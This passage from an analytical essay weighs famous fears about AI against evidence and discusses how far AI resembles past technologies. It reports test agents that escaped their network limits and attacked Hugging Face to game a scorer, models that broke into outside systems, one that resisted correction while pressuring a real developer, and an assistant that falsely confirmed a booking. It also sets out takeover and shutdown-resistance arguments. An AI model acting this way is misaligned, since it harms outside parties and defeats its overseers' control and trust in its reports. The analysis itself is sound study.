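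No large AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, but Amodei spoke of a risk, which can be real even if no attack happens. His fear looks exaggerated for novices using mid-2025 models. It is too early to say for late-2026 models, because nobody has published a comparable trial.

### AI-enabled cyberattack

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The agency's annual reviews provide a rough check on that prediction. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the latest figures, and the earlier ones come from the two previous reviews.

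| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Cases needing the agency's help | Nationally significant attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

If the agency counted the same way each year, the most serious attacks more than doubled in 2025 and then fell below their 2024 level. AI models improved throughout, but the totals didn't increase steadily as the prediction implied they would. The totals exclude unreported attacks, though, and don't separate AI-assisted attacks from the rest.

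More direct evidence supports the agency. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved. A year later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

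The 2024 prediction was partly right. AI now helps attackers, but it is unclear whether total damage has grown. The agency has since made a bolder forecast, which can't be judged yet. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* (2026) reports that the agency expects criminals to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on essential British services by 2028.

Defenders use AI too, which may make future attacks hard to interpret. According to Infobae's *Los bancos se blindaron contra hackers con IA* (2026), researchers used AI in October 2026 to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind as many as 70% of websites, and some British and American government sites went offline for repairs. If no disaster follows, people will probably argue about whether the repairs prevented one, as they still do about Y2K.

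There was also an apparent false alarm in November 2026. Within a few days, a communications failure grounded flights across the United States, Microsoft's email service stopped working for many users, and some JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with their bank accounts. Many people online blamed AI agents. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. Americans filed nearly six million reports of problems in a week, the most in a year, but the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, fewer than the usual five.

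Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that investigators of the worst failure were examining an ordinary possible cause, a contractor's router installation that had overloaded a government communications system. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain that no cyberattack was involved, but passed on an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs were overwhelming older systems. He gave no technical evidence.

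AI may still have contributed indirectly, through fear of AI-enabled attacks. Walker reports that organisations are rushing to repair their software before attackers can use AI to find its flaws, and that rushed repairs can cause outages.

### AI agents that act beyond their instructions

In June 2016 Amodei, Paul Christiano and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They warned that a system trained to pursue a goal might do unintended damage, or find a way to score well without doing its task. Later that year OpenAI described a harmless example, a program that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but instead circled, hitting the same targets for points.

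One fear about AI agents was that an agent would do something its operators never authorised and affect people outside the company. This happened in 2026. A stronger fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an agent.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had reduced their usual safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another. The agents got round both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. They ran programs on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data to a public page. By 19 July they had also gained full control of a group of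 OpenAI's own research computers.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how serious the problem was. They repaired the affected system, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

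OpenAI then stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to the test, so they did not protect Hugging Face, even if the claim is true.

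Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but limited its scope mostly to one week in July. The investigators did not examine the earlier warnings or the later takeover of OpenAI's computers.

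The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their results.

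The August investigations found that some agents, in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, described the attack as probably unauthorised and then carried on. This undercuts early reports suggesting that the agents had not understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they might not even have considered it cheating. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which the investigations do support.

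#### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site held national totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

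The public learned of the breach more than three months later, on 24 September, when Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced it after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI, which was already reviewing how its agents had used the internet, said its models "took actions we did not intend". It later said it had notified more than 100 organisations its agents might have affected, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

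The known damage in Australia was slight. The delay in reporting is more worrying, because an agent that got into a system holding patients' records might also have gone unreported for months.

#### Anthropic's cases and others

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. It later disclosed a fourth case. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes all four.

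| Model | What happened | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered an outsider's system after failing in its attempts to abandon the task | It read a user's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target | It downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | It broke into accounts unrelated to the test, then withdrew | It compromised the accounts |
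| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package | Real computer systems installed the package |

These cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had told its models to break into a fictional target, and someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Google and Meta reported similar break-ins during tests. Setting up the tests correctly would have prevented the damage, although some models carried on after seeing signs that the target was real.

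A later case is harder to blame on the set-up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model invented identities and used them to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic told the model it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack. This is closer to loss of control because the model resisted correction, at least for a while.

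Other incidents were minor. In July a small Anthropic model that was supposed to practise tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic informed the agencies and restricted its models' internet access during testing.

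New cases continue to appear. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran the programs, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them.

Agents have also caused concern in ordinary use. In October several large American banks said they had found AI agents operating in customers' accounts, usually because the customers had handed over their passwords. Some agents appeared to do things nobody had asked for. The banks reported no loss of customers' money, but one executive admitted that they could not tell an authorised agent from one acting outside its instructions. As Infobae points out, it is hard to know whether nothing went wrong or the banks have no way to measure what did.

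#### Evidence about loss of control

Stuart Russell calls the events of 2026 "significant loss of control". OpenAI did lose control of its agents for days, but mainly because it had not noticed what they were doing. Once it noticed, it stopped them. That is reassuring about these agents, but less so about agents that could hide for longer.

Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the attack followed almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. According to a summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), it differed in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Both differences matter a great deal, because the agents were only trying to pass a test and had no evident plans beyond it.

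Some critics think the language of rebellion hides a simpler problem. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as a person. Others blame the companies' poor security. Better security would certainly have prevented several of these incidents. But the researchers of 2016 correctly warned that systems would pursue their goals in ways their designers didn't want, and they didn't claim that AI would rebel.

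Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count includes events far milder than the attack on Hugging Face, and it may have risen partly because journalists and companies had started looking for incidents. Most of the serious cases came from tests of hacking ability, some with reduced safeguards, so we can't tell from them how often an agent would misbehave during an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

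### The verdicts so far

These fears can't give a base rate because there are too few of them and they were obviously chosen for their fame. In only two of the cases, radiology and cyberattacks, did someone predict both what AI would do and what would follow. In both, the prediction about what AI would do has held up better than the one about the consequences.

| Fear | Claim to check | Verdict | What could change it |
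|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Its release would cause a noticeable increase in fake news or spam | Wrong | Nothing for GPT-2, though later models have done some of this |
| Radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Within ten years AI would read scans better and make radiologists redundant | Wrong about jobs, partly right about scans | Hospitals letting AI report on most scans alone |
| Election deepfakes (Etzioni, 2023) | They would make up a large share of false claims in 2024 | Wrong | Nothing for 2024, but later elections need their own verdict |
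| Entry-level jobs (Amodei, 2025) | Half of entry-level office jobs could go by May 2030 | Too early | Employment figures up to 2030 |
| Biological attacks (Amodei, 2023) | AI would soon give many more people the ability to carry them out | Exaggerated for novices with mid-2025 models, too early for newer ones | A larger trial with current models |
| Cyberattacks (NCSC, 2024) | AI would increase their number and impact within two years | Partly right | Better records of which attacks used AI |
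| Agents exceeding their instructions (Amodei, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) | They would cause harm that nobody intended | Right | Nothing, though its frequency is unknown |
| Loss of control | People would be unable to stop or correct an AI system | Too early | An agent that people could not stop after they had noticed it |

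## Whether AI differs from past technologies in ways that matter

The third premise of the argument from past panics is that fears about AI are of the same kind as earlier ones. Every new technology differs from older ones, so novelty alone does not refute the premise. A difference matters if it makes harm more likely or larger, or if it removes something that used to limit harm. For example, when early refrigerators leaked poison, people could limit the harm by studying the failures and building safer machines.

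The word "AI" also covers too many different systems for a single answer. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that it includes both small programs that help detect breast cancer and enormous language models, and that a claim about one may not hold for the other.

People who reject the premise usually point to five features of advanced AI. Its errors may be irreversible, and one model's fault can recur everywhere at once. It pursues goals and may resist correction. Its abilities may grow faster than institutions adapt, and its own builders warn about it. Older technologies have shared most of these features:

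| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Engineered organisms | Automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible errors | Yes, in a war | Yes, if they breed in the wild | Rarely, since exchanges can cancel trades |
| The same fault in many places | Rarely | Yes, where farmers grow one variety | Yes, where firms follow similar rules |
| Goals and resistance | No | They evolve but do not plan | Programs seek profit but do not resist being switched off |
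| Growth faster than institutions | Yes | Partly, though scientists paused in 1974 | Yes |
| Warnings from builders | Yes, in 1945 | Yes, in 1974 | Yes, in 2010 |

None of the three has every feature, so AI may be new in combining them. But precedents aren't always reassuring. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with a lot of help from AI, lists thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds people at thinking) could go wrong. It pairs each with cases in which something similar has already done serious harm. Those cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show how common such failures are. Still, anyone who calls AI a continuation of history has to include past accidents in that history.

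### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for continuity with past technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

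Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the stages through which an invention comes to affect society. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations slowly change how they work. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of language models that led to AI code editors, which individuals then used to create simple apps. Each stage can happen only so quickly, so he and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades even if laboratories advance quickly.

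Some evidence from 2026 fits this view. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reported in February that 80% of firms in a large survey saw no effect from AI on their productivity or employment. It also quoted Sam Altman as saying the spread of AI felt "surprisingly slow". In November, after OpenAI had claimed to have solved hundreds of open mathematical questions, a columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* complained that his bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a funds transfer.

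Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A program might be able to manage a bank's money better than any employee, but it has no power over the money until the bank gives it access. The bank can limit the sums it transfers, record its actions and require a person's approval. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them just by improving its own design. They also argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many chances to intervene.

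Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to be certain. They describe what they consider the middle of the range of outcomes. Their predictions cover a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, but not what comes after that. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan said that threats to humanity's existence were a valid worry. He and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which means helping society withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. They oppose drastic laws based on the fear of superintelligence. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the present harms of AI, such as deepfakes.

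Slow adoption is reassuring about only some harms. A company has to reorganise before it can replace its accountants, but a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) and say the danger from attackers depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. They could fairly reply that better external limits, of the kind they recommend, would have kept the agents off the internet, but the attack still shows that AI can harm another company before it is deployed.

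### Errors that cannot be undone

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies. An agent that spread itself across other people's computers would create a similar problem. Dario Amodei believes a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, could within 6 to 12 months take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

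Engineered organisms show that an irreversible error can be small. In 2003, pollen from a trial of genetically modified grass in Oregon fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away. The grass, which survives a common weedkiller, has grown wild in parts of the state ever since. It is a nuisance to farmers and irrigation managers but has not caused a disaster.

An irreversible error with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic. No country has used one in war since 1945, so people can sometimes manage such a danger without learning from a disaster first. They have also been lucky. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

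The best objection is that most AI errors are as easy to correct as a mistaken booking. People can switch a system off, restore their files and use another model. OpenAI stopped its agents once it noticed them. Those who worry about AI reply that this works only while people can notice a failure and act on it. Engineers usually learn a machine's limits by watching it fail, but they would get no second try with the first system able to defeat every attempt to stop it. That reply depends on a system far more capable than any now known, and one with some reason to resist.

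### One fault in many places

When many organisations rely on the same model, they can all fail at once. Suppose that 1,000 banks each use a different program, and that each program independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, ten banks will fail each day, and the chance that 30 or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. Now suppose that all the banks use one model with the same 1% chance of failing. The average is still ten failures a day, but no bank fails on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day they all fail and none can help the rest.

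Ordinary software already carries this risk. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Automated trading shows that different programs can fail together. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour, as trading programs at many firms reacted to the same falling prices and to one another. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators then introduced automatic halts for individual shares whose prices moved too fast.

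The strongest objection to treating shared faults as a special danger is that a company can correct every copy of its model that it runs, whereas nobody can retrain every careless driver at once. Copies of a model also don't always act alike. For example, many of OpenAI's agents never joined the attack on Hugging Face.

But a company can only repair a fault it has found. Tests may miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, and those conditions may arise in many places at once. AI agents can also pass messages to each other, as the OpenAI agents did, so a bad idea can spread among them. Even so, this is a difference of degree, and people already know some remedies, such as using several models and automatic halts.

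### Systems that pursue goals

Researchers who expect loss of control put most weight on this feature. They do not think that AI will come to hate people. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, presents their case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing in nature stops machines from becoming much more capable than people.
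2. Companies want systems that keep working towards a goal when they meet obstacles, because such systems are more useful.
3. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it. They reward behaviour that looks right during training, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour there.
4. A system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off or altered and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal.
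5. A system much more capable than people would succeed, and it could behave well until it was strong enough to do so.

Stuart Russell illustrates the fourth step with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee while it was off.

*The Problem* concludes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". But it also says that governments could prevent the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy.

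No earlier machine fits this description. A bomb has no aims, and a trading program does nothing to stop a trader from turning it off. Living things do resist human control by evolving. Rootworms collected in Iowa in 2009, for instance, could survive on maize genetically engineered to poison them. But evolution can respond to a poison only after farmers use it, whereas a system that plans could prepare for a safeguard in advance. The nearest precedent is the long experience employers and governments have of controlling people whose goals differ from their own, but those people were about as clever as the ones in charge.

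Critics can accept that each step is possible and still doubt the conclusion. A system with a limited goal, such as finishing a report by Friday, may have little reason to seize power. Language models learn from human writing and further training, and usually do what people ask. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that being capable does not give a system power, since people decide what it can access.

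The incidents of 2026 weaken the first of these objections. OpenAI's agents had the limited goal of passing a test, and they attacked another company to achieve it, though nobody had given them access to that company's servers. But none of the agents tried to take power from people in general, and OpenAI could still stop them. The evidence therefore supports the middle of the argument better than the end, which concerns systems that nobody has built.

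### Capability and institutions

Earlier generations often had decades to adjust to an invention. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, written before the current generation of AI, advises readers not to panic and recalls clergy who blamed the telegraph on the devil, but acknowledges that AI differs in breadth and speed. It says the spindle, a symbol of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which left time for laws to catch up. The essay also said that research on human-like AI was not advancing as fast as people feared, a claim that has dated badly.

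AI may now be speeding up its own development. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. It also reports that Paul Christiano has warned of a real risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Governments have moved more slowly, and *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) describes them as mostly debating, drafting and waiting.

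Institutions have fallen behind technology before. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs less than seven years later. Governments did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. After the half-hour stock market crash of 2010, American regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the speed of research matters less than the speed of adoption. They also doubt that AI can yet do all of the research. In an August 2026 essay, which appears in the list *At a glance*, they argue from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

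Slow adoption gives less protection against loss of control inside an AI company, because the company can use a model for its own research as soon as training ends. The speed of AI therefore matters more for some fears than for others.

AI also differs in how easily outsiders can monitor it. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the 1963 test-ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

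Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which is hard to obtain, and they think rivals can match the best models within months. They conclude that governments should prepare for dangerous abilities to spread, because trying to prevent it would require ever harsher controls. Amodei concludes that countries should try to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself, though he considers this barely possible. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI in November proposed one measure that companies could publish, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Outsiders would still need some way to check the companies' figures.

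If 2027 passes without a takeover, some people will call Christiano's warning another false alarm. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that forecasters who gave such an event a real chance should lose only a little credibility. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover in the coming year a 20% chance, another gives it 1%, and a reader thinks the two are equally likely to be right. After a year without a takeover, the reader should lower the chance that the first forecaster is right from 50% to about 45%. Several such years would lower it much further if that forecaster repeated the 20% estimate each year.

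### Warnings from the builders

Like AI's builders, atomic scientists and the biologists who worked on recombinant DNA warned about their own inventions. Warning about a product while selling it is less common, but it also has a precedent. In October 2010 Thomas Peterffy, a pioneer of computerised trading, criticised what high-speed trading had done to the markets, while his own trading firm was losing business to faster rivals.

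One view is that such warnings are admissions against commercial interest by people who know the technology best. The lead industry spent decades denying that its product did harm. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September 2026 that his company still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, and that AI companies must slow down. Infobae reports that a safety leader at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. A company that cared only about sales would have reason to keep quiet about these risks.

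Luccioni and LaCroix take the opposite view. In the usual moral panic, they say, outsiders such as politicians and editors condemn a group with little power. They call the panic about AI inverted because the people spreading the alarm run the companies that build the technology. They argue that the alarm helps these companies in three ways. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power, which raises the company's value. Talk of a future catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as pollution from data centres and the use of artists' work without permission. And expensive safety rules may keep smaller competitors out.

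Their first point, in response to the comparison with lead, is that what makes an AI model dangerous is often what makes it useful, whereas nobody bought leaded petrol because it was poisonous. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also help the bank find its weak points. A frightening claim about an AI model can therefore attract customers as well as repel them.

The paper is weaker as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. Luccioni and LaCroix offer a theoretical argument and do not measure how warnings affect a company's value or its treatment by regulators. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. Like other critics, they also complain that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from OpenAI's own security failures. This complaint is stronger because it holds however large the danger is.

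Kornbluh quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". The warning is weak evidence, because a company that didn't believe it might well have included it anyway. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a company that does so is harder to sue. Anthropic still went public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

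Amodei's call to slow down is harder to judge. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the first, so it agreed to be watched but not to slow down alone. A general slowdown could also benefit a company that is ahead, an objection that *For AI governance, hard laws over hollow words* in The Indian Express attributes to the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. The article still calls agreement among three fierce competitors "a fire alarm".

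A draft law that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* describes it as similar to, but weaker than, another bill, the FRONTIER Act. This counts against the idea that the company wants whatever rules its warnings would justify. It also doesn't fit well with the theory that the company wants regulation to keep out competitors, since weak rules would do little to stop them.

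Warnings are better evidence when they come from people who gain less from the companies' success. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives, and has since pledged to donate his shares, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, calls for an immediate and indefinite international halt to the development of more powerful AI. A halt would badly damage the companies, so their interests can't easily explain his position. Academics can gain attention and grants by warning about AI, but that is a much weaker motive than a share in a trillion-dollar company.

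People who reassure the public about AI have motives too. Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in early 2026 that talk of doom was scaring people away from investing in AI. Readers may also welcome good news. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, says that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting this as well. That doesn't refute their argument, just as a company's financial stake in AI doesn't refute its warnings.

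### The pauses of 2026

Companies also held back some of their work in 2026, which usually costs more than issuing a warning. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after another agent got round its internet restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

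These decisions suggest that the companies' concern was more than advertising. A company can publish an alarming essay without delaying anything, but a pause loses time when rivals are only months behind. OpenAI also could have sold GPT-6.1, which was finished or nearly finished.

But the pauses were short, and they followed real break-ins. Any company whose product had attacked another business would have reason to stop and repair it, if only to avoid lawsuits. In November OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the same week that Anthropic went public. Paul Berg and his colleagues gave a stronger signal in 1974, when they put off their own experiments before anyone had been harmed.

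The Indian Express reports that Mark Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown because he thinks companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He cites Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. On this view, AI companies hold back faulty products much as carmakers do, which supports the argument that AI resembles past technologies. But the incentive is weaker when strangers bear the harm, and a company can't hold back a system whose fault it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, paused only after its agents had broken into someone else's computers.

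The pauses are therefore good evidence that the companies found it hard to keep their agents within limits. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, because the break-ins alone would have given a company reason to pause.

In December Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes does not. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because they don't know what the company would have earned or whether a delayed model was ready to sell.

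## How to judge a fear about AI, worked on two cases

AI's speed and its pursuit of goals make some fears more plausible but have little effect on others, so people have to judge each fear separately. The procedure below combines forecasting researchers' demand for claims with dates and measures, Thierer's attention to motives, and the search by Rosenberg and colleagues for events that would change people's minds.

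1. State the fear as an event with a size and a date, so that people can later tell whether it happened.
2. Trace the mechanism. Write down everything that has to happen, and mark what somebody has already observed.
3. Ask who gives the warning and what they gain from it. Ask the same about those who dismiss it.
4. Estimate the loss and whether anyone could undo it.
5. Check whether a working correction exists, as opposed to one that somebody has promised.
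6. Choose the nearest reference class, and note how the new case differs from it.
7. Name the observation that would change the verdict.

The steps don't add up to a score. An unlikely event may still deserve precautions if the loss would be enormous and permanent. Nobody has tested whether people who follow the whole procedure judge better than people who don't.

### Mistakes by AI agents that book travel

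"AI agents will ruin people's holidays" is too vague to check. A testable version is that in 2028, at least 1% of the bookings AI agents make will contain an error that costs the traveller more than $100. Those figures are arbitrary, but choosing them in advance stops people from treating one funny story as proof or dismissing a costly mistake as an exception.

Such a loss can occur only if a traveller lets an agent buy something, the agent misunderstands the request or the website, nobody notices before the purchase, and nobody corrects the mistake or compensates the traveller afterwards.

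So far, few travellers let AI agents buy for them. In March 2026, YouGov surveyed more than 5,700 adults in the United States, Britain and India for Expedia Group. Only 8% felt comfortable booking through an AI platform, although 53% were happy for AI to suggest options. The most common worries about letting AI buy were loss of control and the privacy of payment details, at 57% each. "Loss of control" here presumably means losing the final say over a purchase, which is much less serious than being unable to stop an AI system.

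Other figures suggest that agents make few purchases. A sponsored report by Skift, a travel news company, and McKinsey, a consultancy, found that only 2% of consumers currently let AI book for them. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween. AI agents ordered 500 meals and four rides, fewer than two in every million transactions.

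Agents also struggle with booking sites. *Is the Airline Industry Ready for Agent-Led Bookings?* (Khomenko and Weston, 2026) describes two tests by the consultancy Bain & Company. In one, Bain gave three language models 60 requests for flights on the main routes of three large European airlines. The models went directly to an airline's website only about 5% of the time and often sent users to online travel agencies.

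In the other test, Bain tried to book with several airlines and two online travel agencies, using three kinds of tool. It counted an attempt as a success if the tool reached the payment page, which no tool did reliably. The agencies' own plug-ins worked mainly as search boxes. Agents that operate a web browser often took 5 to 30 minutes and got stuck on calendars and security checks. Chatbots claimed they could create links with the traveller's details already filled in, but consistently failed to.

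Bain's measure provides little evidence about wrong bookings, because a tool that reached the payment page for the wrong flight would have counted as a success. A tool that got stuck would have counted as a failure, even though it only wasted the traveller's time. Bain also advises airlines to rebuild their systems for AI agents, which is work that consultancies sell.

Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* describes a test from November 2026 that got further. Asked for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún, Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find one for $767, filled in the forms and asked permission before buying. Google's ordinary AI search then found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. Trusting the agent would have cost an extra $138, which is above the $100 threshold, although people may disagree about whether missing a cheaper fare is an error.

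View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) describes a clearer mistake. In August, Colleen McCarthy asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles but keep her flight home. The assistant told her it had done so, but Delta's refund record shows that it had cancelled both. She said the airline would not restore her flight home and wanted nearly twice as much for a new one. The post suggests that the assistant may have described her request without checking what the ticketing system had done. It also says that Delta's human staff have made similar mistakes.

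This was the airline's own assistant, and it was changing a booking rather than making one. Still, the case shows that an agent can make a costly error and then give a false confirmation.

### Who gains from distrust of booking agents

Expedia gains when travellers distrust chatbots, because it wants them to book with Expedia instead. In *The AI Trust Gap*, Amatriain, the company's head of AI, writes that chatbots can't call a hotel at 2am to fix a booking and that "only a trusted travel brand can". The survey also found that 68% of people preferred "a trusted travel brand" to AI. If YouGov used that phrase in its question, the wording favoured that answer. Skift (2026) points out that Expedia is itself expanding on AI platforms.

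The survey is reasonable evidence that people hesitate, especially as the Skift and McKinsey figure is lower still, but not that agents make many mistakes. Travellers also hesitated to type in their card numbers in 1999, and that didn't show how often thieves stole the numbers.

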